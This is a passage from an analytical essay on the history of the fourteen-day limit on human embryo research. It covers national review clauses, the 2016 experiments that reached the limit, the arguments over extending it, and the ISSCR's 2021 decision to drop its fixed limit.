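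So the fourteen days are an upper bound, and the law does not change them. In 2023 the Dutch Health Council advised raising the limit to 28 days, but neither the members' bill nor a government bill that the lower house passed on 2 June 2026 did so. The government bill keeps the fourteen days and extends the limit to some embryo models. The Eerste Kamer's *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie* (2026) sets out how to count the days for these models. Once the stem cells form a structure that organises itself, scientists estimate how many days of development it has already reached and subtract that number from fourteen. A model that starts out resembling a five-day embryo would have nine days left.

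During the debate on the government bill, one member of the lower house argued that the field is developing so fast that the next evaluation should take place within two years and examine whether the law can keep up (Vliegenthart, 2026, *Motie van het lid Vliegenthart*). Dutch evaluations have usually come six to nine years apart.

### Australia: a review on time and a law within a year

In December 2002 Australia's federal Parliament passed two laws, one banning human cloning and one regulating research on embryos left over from IVF. Keeping an embryo alive outside the body for more than fourteen days became a crime. Each law also required the responsible minister to commission an independent review soon after the law's second anniversary, and the reviewers had to report before the third.

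The laws also contained a true sunset clause. Scientists could use only embryos created before 5 April 2002, a condition meant to discourage clinics from producing extra embryos for research. This restriction expired automatically in April 2005, while the rest of the licensing system stayed in force.

The government appointed a committee of six in June 2005 under John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, and it reported that December, within the deadline. Its most disputed recommendation was to let scientists create embryos by cloning, which means moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg that has lost its own. Scientists would need a licence, could not transfer the embryo to a woman, and would have to stop growing it by the fourteenth day. The committee hoped that the embryos would provide stem cells matched to individual patients.

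The cabinet at first decided to leave the law unchanged. Members of the governing parties objected, and the prime minister, John Howard, agreed to a free vote. Kay Patterson, a former health minister who had helped pass the 2002 laws, introduced a bill based on the Lockhart report. The Senate approved it on 7 November 2006 by 34 votes to 32, and the House of Representatives approved it a month later by 82 to 62, although Howard and the leader of the opposition voted against it.

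The review clause seems to have mattered here, because the government did not want to change the law and would otherwise have had no reason to commission a report that recommended doing so. But the clause could only produce the report. Changing the law depended on a senator who was willing to write a bill and on party leaders who let members vote as they chose. Two votes the other way in the Senate would have defeated the bill, and the Lockhart report, like the Dutch evaluations, would not have led to a change in the law.

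The 2006 act required a second independent review after three years. A committee under another retired judge, Peter Heerey, reported in 2011 and recommended keeping the law much as it was. Parliament amended the legislation again in 2022 so that doctors could use a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. The fourteen-day limit has stayed the same throughout.

### Canada: a review that never happened

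Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 set up a federal agency to license fertility clinics and embryo research. It also required a parliamentary committee to review the Act within three years after the section creating the agency took effect. That section took effect in January 2006, so the review was due by January 2009.

No committee seems to have carried out the review. Quebec had challenged much of the Act in court, arguing that regulating clinics was a provincial matter, so members of Parliament could reasonably wait to learn which parts would survive. The Supreme Court settled that in December 2010, when it struck down many of them. The review still seems not to have taken place by 2012, when the government closed the agency through a budget law, or afterwards.

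Quebec had not challenged the criminal prohibitions, so the fourteen-day limit remained in force with its original wording. The Canadian review clause was weaker than the Australian one because it did not make a particular minister responsible for starting the review. It referred to whichever committee Parliament might designate, so no particular person was in breach of the Act when Parliament designated none.

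### The clauses compared

The table includes the American rule for comparison, although it was a condition for funding and did not require anyone to revise the law.

| Law and clause | Due | What happened, and when | Result | Did the 14-day limit move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1994: Parliament to re-examine within five years | 1999 | New law in August 2004 | Ban on embryo research kept, with exceptions for five years | No number in the law |
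| France, 2004: the same | 2009 | New law in July 2011 | Exceptions no longer limited in time | No number in the law |
| France, 2011: re-examination within seven years | 2018 | New law in August 2021 | Wider revision of bioethics law | Entered the law for the first time |
| France, 2021: the same | August 2028 | Public debates began in 2026 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Netherlands, 2002: ministers to propose ending the ban on creating embryos within five years | 1 September 2007 | Parliament deleted the deadline in 2008 and voted to lift the ban in November 2026 | Created embryos permitted once the law takes effect | No |
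| Australia, 2002: independent report before the third anniversary | December 2005 | Lockhart report, December 2005 | Cloned embryos permitted for research from the 2006 act | No |
| Australia, 2006: second independent review after three years | From December 2009 | Heerey report, 2011 | Law kept largely as it was | No |
| Canada, 2004: review by a parliamentary committee within three years | January 2009 | No review | Law unchanged by the clause | No |
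| United States, 1975: board must review IVF projects before funding | No date | Board lapsed in 1980, requirement repealed in 1993 | No federal funding for IVF research | No national law sets one |

Legislators who were supposed to review their own laws did so late or not at all. Australian ministers had to assign their country's two reviews to outsiders, and both reviews took place, the first on time. Four countries are too few to prove that using outsiders made the difference. Scientists also had a strong interest in the subject Australia was debating, and Australian governments did not depend on a religious party that could veto the result.

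Most of the reviews in the table are weak evidence that reviews tend to leave the fourteen-day limit alone, because a committee sitting in 2005 or 2011 had no practical reason to lengthen a limit that no laboratory could reach. The French revision that ended in 2021 is the only scheduled review in the table that a parliament completed after laboratories had kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. By then, French legislators had evidence that the limit was holding back experiments, and they chose fourteen days.

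## 2016 to 2020: experiments reach the limit and the case for moving it is argued

On 4 May 2016 two teams, one at the University of Cambridge and the other at Rockefeller University in New York, reported that they had kept human embryos developing in the laboratory for almost two weeks. Both ended their experiments because of the 14-day limit, which no laboratory had come close to before. On the same day the journal Nature published a commentary by the bioethicists Insoo Hyun and Josephine Johnston and the research administrator Amy Wilkerson, who proposed re-examining the limit.

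### Growing embryos past implantation

Accounts differ on how long human embryos had been cultured before 2016. The University of Cambridge said in its announcement that there had been no system for culturing them beyond day 7. Warnock (2017), in an article for the Progress Educational Trust, put the record at nine days and said most embryos had survived only three to five. Either way, until 2016 cultured embryos stopped developing at about the age when they would normally implant.

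The solution came from work on mice in the laboratory of the Cambridge biologist Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz. Morris (2017), who used to work there, describes it in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*. In the 1970s, other researchers had tried to culture mouse embryos through implantation, with limited success. In 2012 the Cambridge group placed mouse embryos on a soft gel coated with collagen and fed them a liquid containing serum from human umbilical cords. About 80% of the embryos attached, and around half of those grew into the cup shape that a mouse embryo takes after implantation. The serum varied from batch to batch, so the group replaced it with a manufactured substitute. It also found that embryos would attach directly to plastic.

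The group then adapted the method to human embryos and taught it to Alessia Deglincerti of the Rockefeller team. Morris praises this as good practice because a second laboratory could check the result. The two teams used the same basic method and Zernicka-Goetz co-authored both papers, so they were only partly independent, though *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* calls them independent.

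*Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues* (Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues, 2016) describes the Cambridge experiments, which used spare embryos donated by couples having IVF. The researchers thawed the embryos, discarded any that looked abnormal, and dissolved the shell around the rest. They put each blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells, in a plastic dish with one growth liquid for two days and then changed to another. By the end of day 7 the ball had collapsed and stuck to the dish. The embryos then grew until day 12 or 13.

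Only five embryos provided the evidence for days 12 and 13, and three of them developed correctly. Most of the detailed evidence comes from 59 embryos that the researchers preserved at various ages up to day 11 and stained to identify the types of cell. The epiblast, the group of cells that will form the body, had survived in 29 of these. In nine of the 29, it had organised itself around a small cavity, as it must for development to continue. Some of the others may have been too young to have a cavity, so nine out of 59 probably understates how often one would form. The method was also sensitive to its conditions. The researchers kept another 20 embryos in the low-oxygen air that IVF clinics increasingly use, and the epiblast survived in none of them.

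In the successful embryos, the epiblast grew from about 20 cells on day 7 or 8 to an average of 328 by day 11. It flattened into a disc, a second cavity appeared where the yolk sac would be, and the outer cells began to separate into two kinds of placental tissue. The Rockefeller scientists had expected an embryo to need signals from its mother to get this far. They still think the two exchange signals, but they found that development up to day 12 did not depend on them, according to Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*.

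The cultured embryos grew without a uterus, so the experiments could not show how an embryo and its mother affect each other. Shahbazi and colleagues accepted that their system might not reproduce every aspect of natural development. They judged it by comparing its embryos with a historical collection of preserved embryos, which has very few specimens of this age. The Rockefeller team reported normal development only up to day 12, although its experiments ran until day 14.

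The two teams had different reasons to obey the limit. In Cambridge, continuing would have been a crime, and Warnock mentions an embryo that researchers destroyed on day 13, the last day British law allows. No American law required the privately funded Rockefeller team to stop, but it followed international guidelines and stopped on day 14.

### Could a human embryo develop past day 14?

The 2016 experiments left this question open, because both teams stopped while some of their embryos were still growing. Later work on human embryos refined the method within the same fourteen days. In 2020 a team in China used a three-dimensional culture, which lets the embryo keep more of its natural shape, and reported the first signs of a primitive streak at about day 14. The bioethics news site BioEdge, reporting on a 2021 proposal to relax the limit, described culture beyond two weeks as likely to be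 possible, rather than as already achieved.

The best evidence comes from monkeys, whose early development is more like ours than mouse development is. In 1989 researchers grew rhesus monkey embryos to the blastocyst stage but not much further. In 1995 another group cultured marmoset blastocysts for four to six days and saw an amniotic cavity form. Two studies in 2019 kept embryos of the cynomolgus monkey, a kind of macaque, developing until about day 20, according to *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a January 2026 review. These embryos had passed early gastrulation, the stage that the limit prevents anyone from studying in a human embryo. In 2023 two teams in China reached about day 25, by which time the monkey embryos were starting to form a nervous system.

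Chinese scientists used these results to argue for changing the rule. In *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) pointed out that researchers had ended the 2016 cultures for ethical reasons, not because of technical failure, and inferred from the work on monkeys and mice that longer human cultures were feasible. Their Beijing laboratory was one of those involved in the monkey research, so they knew the method well and had an interest in using it.

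The inference from monkey to human embryos is reasonable, but it has gaps. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, which explains the thinking behind the guidelines that stem cell scientists adopted in 2021, gives a slightly higher figure for the monkey cultures, 21 days. It concludes that human culture past day 14 should be technically feasible, but warns against assuming that monkey and human embryos are equivalent. *A comprehensive review*, a 2024 survey of embryo models, reports that the risk of abnormal development rises the longer an embryo stays in a dish. A record of 20 or 25 days also describes only the embryos that lasted longest, and leaves out how many died earlier and how many of the survivors were normal.

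Embryos may also develop more slowly in a dish. *Current Status of Synthetic Mammalian Embryo Models*, another review, compares one laboratory-made structure both to monkey embryos cultured for 23 to 25 days and to embryos that had spent about 20 days in the body. If that comparison is sound, cultured embryos develop several days behind those in the body. A human embryo in a dish might then reach its fourteenth day before it had developed as far as the Warnock Committee expected. In that case, the limit would be stricter in practice than the committee intended.

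The only way to know for certain whether researchers could use a longer limit is to grow a human embryo past day 14, which the current limit forbids. Anyone considering whether to move the limit therefore has to decide without knowing this.

### The argument for reconsidering the limit

The commentary by Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston was the starting point for most of the later debate. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research* summarises it. Set out in steps, with the assumptions filled in, the argument is:

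1. The limit was a compromise. It made room for research while respecting people's different moral views, and its authors never claimed that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14.
2. For decades the limit cost researchers nothing, because nobody could reach it.
3. It now has a cost, because it stops experiments that laboratories could probably carry out.
4. Scientists, officials and the public should therefore consider whether the limit still does what it was meant to do.

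The conclusion is modest, because people who accept the four steps can still re-examine the limit and decide that it is in the right place. Johnston said that the passage of more than 35 years would be enough to justify re-examining the limit, and that doing so need not lead to overturning it. Others went further, including Morris, who thought there was already a strong argument for extending the limit so that scientists could study gastrulation and what comes after it.

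### Whose compromise was it?

The historical evidence supports the first step. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also concludes that the Warnock Committee did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. The sociologist Sarah Franklin, quoted in Prospect magazine, called the limit a "distinctively English form of pragmatism", in which several partly conflicting arguments led to the same number.

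But the limit may rest on a principle even if it was a compromise. Some people agree with the committee that the beginning of an individual's development matters morally, so they see the difference between day 13 and day 16 as more than a matter of policy. Monahan (2016), in *Why this lab-grown human embryo has reignited an old ethical debate*, predicted resistance both from people who think the rule has a firm moral basis and from those who oppose all embryo research.

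The limit was also a compromise with people who supported embryo research in 1990, or stopped resisting it, because it would end at fourteen days. Warnock later told BioNews, a news site published by the Progress Educational Trust, that her committee's proposals got through Parliament only because of the fixed number. If she was right, scientists received something valuable in exchange for a promise that did not restrict their work until 2016. Asking to change the terms as soon as it did looks like bad faith.

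Supporters of a review can reply that the limit was never a contract. The firmest opponents didn't agree to it, since 193 MPs voted against allowing research at all, and no Parliament can bind a later one. This is legally correct, but a political obligation remains because the public's trust in the limit depended on the expectation that it would last. The first step of the argument is therefore compatible with changing the limit, but it is a reason to seek wide agreement first. Hyun and his colleagues seem to accept this, since respect for the views of a diverse society was one of the two purposes they found in the rule.

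### What the limit costs

Hardly anyone disputes that researchers lacked the means to break the limit before 2016. Monahan began his report of the experiments by saying that a rule is easy to obey when nobody can break it. But critics can use the same fact against supporters of embryo research, who had often cited the limit's long survival as proof that scientists would respect it. If researchers could not have broken the limit before 2016, its survival until then is very weak evidence of how they would behave once they could.

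The third step depends on what researchers would learn after day 14. Mistakes during gastrulation may cause miscarriages and birth defects. Morris estimates that 60 to 70% of all embryos die spontaneously, largely because of defects in development. Animals are an imperfect substitute for human embryos in this research. In the first human cultures, scientists found a tissue next to the yolk sac that they could not have predicted from mice.

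Much of what the two teams promised in 2016 did not require a longer limit. The Cambridge announcement stressed that only about one in four IVF attempts succeeds and that failure to implant is a major cause of early loss. Implantation takes place in the second week, which researchers could already study. Ali Brivanlou, who led the Rockefeller team, said he would go back to the first day and work forward systematically, which he could start doing under the existing limit.

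Longer culture would also reveal little about one of the main suspected causes of pregnancy loss, because the dish contains no maternal tissue. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Comments on ‘In vitro culture of cynomolgus monkey embryos beyond early gastrulation’*, attribute about 60% of human pregnancy losses soon after implantation mainly to a disturbance in the exchange between mother and embryo. Longer culture would help more with losses that begin inside the embryo, but estimates of their number vary.

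So the limit does hold back research, but in 2016 it was uncertain by how much, and most of the loss lay in the future. Five years later the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of human biotechnology, observed in *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* that the science had probably not advanced as solidly as researchers had hoped. That judgement may be harsh, given the monkey cultures of 2019. But those who want the extra days have to show what those days would reveal, and a laboratory that has made full use of the second week can make that case more convincingly.

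### Was it ever a limit?

Some critics reject the argument that the limit should be reconsidered because it now prevents useful research. Any limit does this once scientists can reach it, they argue, and if that is a reason to move it, the limit only ever applied to things nobody could do.

In 2016 Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics objected that Britain "cannot just continue to prohibit what is useless and legalise what becomes useful". He also thought that the Warnock Report had never coherently explained why an embryo deserves respect, and that a later limit would have the same defect. The timing of the calls to revise the rule helped his case, because they came together with praise for the experiments, as Cavaliere notes in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017).

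There are two good replies. First, the limit was useful before anyone reached it. It reassured the public and gave inspectors something to check, and without it Parliament might have banned embryo research entirely. Second, reconsidering a limit because someone has reached it is different from moving it for that reason. In 1984 nobody knew what an embryo would do in a dish in its second week, so it is natural to look again once that is known.

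The second reply is convincing only if reviewers could decide to keep the limit. If people expect every review to produce an extension, MacKellar's description is accurate, whatever the reviewers call it. The Center for Genetics and Society has compared the 14-day limit to a speed limit, which is also somewhat arbitrary but still useful. The comparison supports keeping the number, but it leaves out part of what was new in 2016. Drivers could always exceed the speed limit, so the authorities knew from the start what people gave up by obeying it and whether they would obey. Embryologists were first in that position in 2016, a quarter of a century after the British limit became law.

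### Have the reasons of 1984 changed?

A human embryo on day 15 is no different now from when the Warnock Committee met, and identical twins still can't form after the primitive streak appears. Someone who accepted the committee's moral reasoning in 1984 might therefore say that better culture methods are no reason to abandon it.

Supporters of an extension can answer that the committee believed a good enough reason could outweigh the embryo's claim to protection, and that the possible benefits are larger now that scientists can realistically obtain them. On this view, the same moral principles now apply to different facts.

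This answer is incomplete, because the committee also set a time limit that applied however great the benefits were. It believed that people needed a firm boundary as well as a careful weighing of each project. A larger benefit can justify more research within that boundary, but to move it, critics need to show that a later one would reassure people equally well or that the public no longer needs the reassurance. An article published by the Progress Educational Trust argues that if the benefits of longer research go to society, the possible harms to society should be weighed along with the harms to embryos.

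The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, who is not generally keen on regulating biotechnology, wrote in 2016 that he could see no line after day 14 that would be politically acceptable or, for most people, morally acceptable. He mentioned twelve weeks, which many European abortion laws use, and the point at which a fetus can survive outside the uterus. Both are far too late to be plausible limits for laboratory research, but there were other candidates nearer to day 14, including the first sign of a nervous system, which the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had preferred in 1984. Greely is more convincing about what the public would accept, because a limit based on the nervous system appeals mainly to people who think the capacity to feel is what matters, whereas people with several different views could accept fourteen days.

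### The slippery slope

The three members of the Warnock Committee who opposed all embryo research had predicted that any limits on it would erode. Since 2016, politicians have heard this objection more often than any other. It combines the logical claim that if useful knowledge justifies two more days, it will justify the two days after that, with the prediction that politicians who have extended the limit once will find it harder to refuse the next request.

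The logical slippery-slope argument is correct about any proposal that relies on usefulness alone, because every additional day of development would teach scientists something. A proposal escapes the objection if its reason to stop at the new limit is as good as its reason for leaving the old one. This test is demanding, especially for gradual extensions. The proposals of 2021 included steps of two or three days, up to at least day 18. According to BioEdge, Hyun and colleagues set out six principles that year for deciding whether research could go beyond day 14 in small, measured steps, and concluded that this was the only realistic way forward. Small steps let regulators learn from each stage before they allow the next, but they leave open where the process ends, which is what worries people about a slippery slope.

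In 1990 the opponents predicted that scientists would soon ignore a limit on embryo research, as they believed doctors had done with limits on late abortion. Warnock replied, citing Aristotle, that a past case is a guide to a future one only if the two are closely alike. Doctors who perform late abortions can point to urgent human need in a particular case, but nobody can claim such a need for keeping an embryo alive in a dish beyond fourteen days.

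British history since then gives some support to each side. The range of permitted research grew in 2001 and 2008. The limit stayed at fourteen days, but for most of that time researchers could not have used more. The years after 2016 are therefore a better test. Legislators in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia have kept or adopted the fourteen-day limit even though laboratories can now reach it. Ten years is a short time and opponents may yet be proved right, but the quick slide some of them feared has not happened in legislation.

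The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American research group that opposes abortion, regards the fourteen-day rule itself as the slippery slope and would have preferred a limit of zero days. On this view, society crossed the boundary when it allowed any embryo research, and no decision about day 15 could restore it. People who hold this view have no special reason to defend fourteen days, except to prevent something worse.

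### Warnock's later view

Warnock lived to see the experiments, and she opposed an early extension of the limit. She agreed with scientists that longer cultures could teach them a great deal. But in comments the Science Museum reported, she argued that the public needed more time to understand what researchers wanted to do, and that moving quickly to about 21 days would stir up fears of a slippery slope.

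She explained her position most fully in the 2017 article. Scientists had persuaded her that extending the limit by only two or three days would reveal a surprising amount, and she conceded that her committee had perhaps been too cautious. Even so, she "reluctantly" advised researchers to make full use of the days up to fourteen before asking for more. She said she was not proud of her timidity, which she attributed entirely to politics rather than science.

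Her political argument was that opponents of embryo research now had a better case than in 1990. They could say that the rule had survived only because nobody could break it, and that the rush down the slippery slope would follow now that somebody could. If ministers reopened the law to gain a few days, they might use the debate to attack everything Parliament had permitted since 1990. She thought that only a fixed and invariable obstacle could block the slope, and that a limit that moved as soon as researchers reached it would not be fixed.

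She also defended setting the limit as a number of days. If the law had set it by stage of development, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have claimed that it was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate each case. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a more recent commentary in the Hastings Center Report, attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust they produced, and urges caution about changing it.

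Warnock may have overestimated the danger in Parliament. When the government reopened the law in 2008, opponents failed to remove any of the main permissions, and the vote on combined human and animal embryos was not close. But she had watched these debates for more than thirty years, and she was weighing a modest gain against the loss of the whole system. It could be reasonable not to risk that loss even if it was unlikely.

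Her advice to use the existing days first resembles a trigger clause, since it made reconsideration depend on what researchers had done rather than on a date. She didn't explain how anyone would know when they had done enough. She was firmer in her 2018 interview with BioNews, where she hoped the limit would not be extended, saw no reason to change it "at the moment", and did not think the country needed another committee like hers.

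That last answer does not fit easily with her article of the year before, which warned that changing the rule would probably take something as elaborate as the original inquiry. She wrote there that Parliament would never have permitted IVF and stem cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone. In her view, people deeply suspect that scientists will do anything to increase knowledge, and her committee overcame this suspicion partly because most of its members were not scientists and it took evidence from many outside bodies. She died in 2019. The British government had not set up a second inquiry, and a society of scientists made the next important decision about the limit.

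## 2021: the International Society for Stem Cell Research drops the fixed limit

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) published new guidelines that no longer prohibited growing a human embryo past fourteen days. The society had ruled this out since its first guidelines in 2006. The new guidelines set no later limit.

### A society that cannot make law

The American biologist Leonard Zon started the society early in this century, when governments were debating how to regulate embryonic stem cells. Scientists had no organised international forum for discussing the same questions, according to *100 plus years of stem cell research*. The society has held annual meetings since 2003, which drew about 500 people at first. It had nearly 4,000 members in more than 65 countries when it announced the new guidelines (ISSCR, 2021).

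The society cannot inspect a laboratory, withdraw a licence or fine anyone, so the force of its guidelines depends on other bodies. The 2016 version recommended that universities and the profession enforce it through self-regulation. A university committee can use the guidelines to judge a project, a funder can make compliance a condition of a grant, and a journal can refuse a paper that breaches them. The society claims that journals have long relied on its guidelines as the international standard, and that countries with no oversight system can use them to build one.

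Journals may not check compliance closely. Since October 2023 the society's own journal, Stem Cell Reports, has required authors to complete a checklist based on a separate set of ISSCR laboratory standards. *Enhancing rigor and reproducibility* reports that the editors only scanned the forms, and that many in a small sample were incomplete. Editors would probably examine a paper about a fifteen-day embryo more closely than one that described its cells poorly. The guidelines have also restrained researchers without enforcement by journals. The privately funded Rockefeller team stopped its embryo cultures in 2016 although no American law required it to.

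The society's decision mattered most in research-intensive countries with no national legal limit. Lovell-Badge (2022) counted four of these, including the United States, in *The 14-day rule*, a presentation to the British regulator's scientific advisers. Some American states do have relevant laws.

### The 2016 and 2021 texts compared

The 2016 guidelines came out on 12 May, eight days after the two teams reported growing embryos for almost two weeks. The guidelines divided research into routine work that needed only light review, sensitive work that needed specialised review, and impermissible work. In *Setting global standards for stem cell research and clinical translation*, Daley, Hyun and colleagues gave reproductive cloning and embryo culture past day 14 as examples of impermissible work.

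Daley and colleagues mentioned the new experiments and the calls to reassess the limit, and wrote that the society would have to re-examine the line between permissible and impermissible work over time. But the society's board had approved the guidelines in December 2015, before the results were public, so it did not have to decide in that edition whether to keep a limit that was now stopping experiments.

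| Subject | 2016 guidelines | 2021 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Routine stem cell research | Category 1: exempt from specialised review | Category 1A: exempt. Category 1B: reportable, normally without further review |
| Growing embryos up to 14 days or the primitive streak | Category 2: permissible after specialised review | Category 2: the same |
| Growing embryos past that point | Category 3: prohibited | In no category, but open to specialised review under certain conditions |
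| Growing models of the whole embryo past that point | Category 3: prohibited | Category 2: no fixed limit, but only for the minimum time necessary |
| Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo | Category 3: prohibited | Category 3A: currently not permitted |
| Reproductive cloning | Category 3: prohibited | Category 3B: prohibited |

The conditions for growing embryos past day 14 are in a separate recommendation in ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2021). The society called on national academies, scientific societies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about longer culture. Specialised reviewers could then consider a project if:

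- there was "broad public support" in the country or region;
- local policies and regulations permitted the work;
- the scientific aims made the extra time in culture necessary and justified it;
- the researchers used as few embryos as possible.

The society did not define broad public support or name anyone to judge whether it exists. This hardly matters in a country with a legal limit, because the legislature has to change the law first, but elsewhere the reviewers may have to judge public support themselves. The guidelines allow a single institution to conduct the review, so the reviewers could be a committee at the researcher's own university, although its members must include ethicists and people from outside the institution.

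The recommendation also does not explicitly say that researchers must stop at day 14 until the conditions are met. Readers have to infer this from the order of the sentences, whereas the 2016 guidelines included the limit in their list of impermissible research.

The new guidelines changed no country's law, so growing an embryo to day 15 remained a crime in Britain, Canada and Australia.

### How the society reached its decision

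Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, chaired the task force that revised the guidelines. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Janet Rossant of the Gairdner Foundation in Toronto led the eleven-member working group on embryos. Nine of the eleven were laboratory scientists, including Ali Brivanlou, whose Rockefeller team had stopped at the limit in 2016, and Kathy Niakan, who studies human embryos at the Crick and Cambridge. The other two, Debra Mathews and Kazuto Kato, worked mainly on ethics and policy.

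More lawyers and bioethicists took part in the wider revision. *ISSCR guidelines for stem cell research and clinical translation* (Lovell-Badge, Anthony and colleagues, 2021) summarises the revision and has 47 authors. One of them is Insoo Hyun, who co-wrote the 2016 commentary asking for the limit to be re-examined.

The working group debated for fourteen months and described its reasoning in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*. Those who wanted to keep the limit for now argued that scientists had only just become able to study the second week and still had much to learn. They also thought scientists owed the public an account of what the original compromise had achieved, including how research on the first seven days had helped patients. The culture methods also needed work, since the embryos did not consistently keep a yolk sac cavity.

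Members who favoured a longer limit argued that little was known about development between the second and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail. Disorders of the heart and neural tube begin in this period, and studying them would require growing embryos to about day 26 to 30. Scientists also needed real embryos of this age to check the accuracy of embryo models, which could replace embryos in research if they proved reliable. Growing embryos for longer could reduce experiments on monkeys. Most of the donated embryos were left over from IVF and would otherwise be destroyed.

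Most of the group favoured moving the limit and some members dissented, but all eventually agreed to take longer culture off the prohibited list. This was probably easier than agreeing on a new number, because members who wanted 21 days, 28 days or no change could all accept leaving the decision to each country. The Warnock Committee's members also held different moral views, but they reached agreement by choosing a number.

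The society's task force, board and ethics committee then reviewed the proposals, as did outside peer reviewers and invited experts in regulation and ethics. The board approved the final text in December 2020, five months before publication.

The previous revision was more open. In June 2015 the society published a draft, allowed three months for public comment and wrote to 110 individuals and organisations. It received 85 responses, 32 of them from the United States, and the respondents included the British regulator, patient groups and Catholic organisations. ISSCR's *Acknowledgements* (2021) thanks many individuals and organisations for commenting on a draft of the 2021 revision, so outsiders did see it. But neither the acknowledgements nor the working group's account mentions an open comment period, and the recommendation on longer culture refers to the conversation with the public as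 still to come.

The working group also said that it acted then because the society revised its guidelines only every five years and members felt the time had come for a public discussion. Waiting seemed to mean waiting until 2026, so the fixed review date helped bring the decision forward. This was a weak reason for haste, because the society set its own schedule and could revise a single section at any time, as it did in 2025 when it updated only the parts on embryo models.

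### Removing the limit before the public debate

In February 2021, after the society's board had made its decision but three months before the guidelines appeared, *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* argued that any reassessment of the limit needed broad public participation. It noted that the American board of 1979 and the Warnock Committee had both consulted the public.

An article from the Royal Society of Canada made the objection most forcefully. It supported a public debate on the 14-day limit but argued there was "no legitimate reason" to remove the limit before that debate took place. It said that doing so changed the facts on paper and possibly in practice. It also criticized the stem cell society for asking only whether to lengthen the limit, when people could just as well discuss shortening it.

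The society's representatives replied that they had only started a debate. Clark said that the society "has not abandoned the 14-day rule", according to The Niche, a stem cell blog. Lovell-Badge wrote that applying the guidelines would "demand extensive public engagement", according to BioNews' *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*. Hyun said the society was encouraging each jurisdiction to discuss with its public whether to allow research a little past day 14. The working group had warned against assuming public support for an extension.

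These replies show that the society wanted a debate, but they don't explain why it had to remove the limit first. Category 3A of the new guidelines would have suited longer culture well. It is for research that should not go ahead for now because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues, though there may be good reasons to permit it later. Putting longer culture there would have kept the prohibition in place during the discussion. The working group's reason for lifting the prohibition was that a blanket one "could inhibit important research directions", but a temporary one would have inhibited them only until the discussion ended.

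Some of the debate has taken place since 2021. No legislature has extended the limit, so the society's decision did not settle the matter. The Canadian article was right about the direction of the discussion, however, because the Dutch Health Council and the British regulator both proposed a longer limit. Scientists had been asking for more time since 2016, so the two bodies might have proposed this even if the society had waited.

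### No end point

Hank Greely, the Stanford law professor who in 2016 could see no acceptable line after day 14, objected that the new guidelines had no end point. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, who writes the blog The Niche, thought that anyone going past 14 days needed a clear line, such as 21 days, "even if it is arbitrary". He accepted that the society was not advocating culturing embryos for longer and expected many countries and institutions to keep to 14 days, but he feared that others would each set their own limits.

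Before the guidelines appeared, Hyun and colleagues urged the society to consider "a cautious, stepwise approach" to research past day 14, the medical publisher EMJ reported. The society adopted the idea that each project needs its own justification but did not set out any steps.

Lovell-Badge answered that "we're not simply giving green lights" and that he expected reviewers to be tougher the longer a researcher wanted to culture an embryo, according to Scientific American. In The Independent he described the rules as relaxed rather than abandoned. Case-by-case review gives each project an end point, because researchers have to say how long they need and why.

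This may be enough to stop a badly justified experiment, but the public can't monitor it as easily as a fixed limit. People can remember fourteen days and check whether a laboratory has kept to it, but they can't easily find out which duration a committee approved for one experiment or compare it with what another committee approved elsewhere. Lovell-Badge similarly noted in his 2022 presentation that a number like 14 days is very simple for everyone to understand and operate.

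ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) repeats the 2021 recommendation unchanged, so there is still no fixed limit for embryos. For embryo models, however, it requires each project to propose a time limit and rules out open-ended culture. The society had therefore accepted the critics' principle for embryo models, which most countries do not legally treat as embryos, but had not written it into its recommendation on embryos.

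### Scientists revising their own limit

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of human biotechnology, subtitled its criticism "Stem cell research organization wants fewer rules". The working group did include people whose research the limit had stopped. By contrast, most members of the Warnock Committee were not scientists, and Warnock thought this had helped it overcome public suspicion.

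The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* also objected to splitting the prohibited category into 3A and 3B, because the split made some prohibitions look temporary. Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, for example, moved from the prohibited category to "currently not permitted". The objection to the wording was reasonable, but the new label was also more accurate. Scientists had prohibited the procedure mainly because it was unsafe, and that reason would weaken if it became safe.

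Hyun argued that the limit was a compromise between different views about embryos. Bioethics Today's *Gaps in the New Human Embryo Research Guidelines* accepted this as a description of the Warnock Report but asked what had changed to justify a new balance. The dispute about embryos continued in some countries. Better culture methods had changed what scientists could gain from embryo research, but its opponents still objected for the same reasons. The society's best answer was that it left each country to set the new balance, but this works only where someone other than the researchers can decide.

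Having these scientists on the working group does not by itself prove bias. Only people who culture embryos know how reliable the methods are, and they were candid about the problems. They recorded their disagreements and published the arguments against their own decision. The society has also tightened its guidelines since then, as the 2025 update extended specialised review to simpler embryo models that were previously exempt. But a body of researchers that removes a limit on its own members' work needs an independent check, and the reviewers of the 2021 guidelines were mostly the society's own committees and experts it had chosen.

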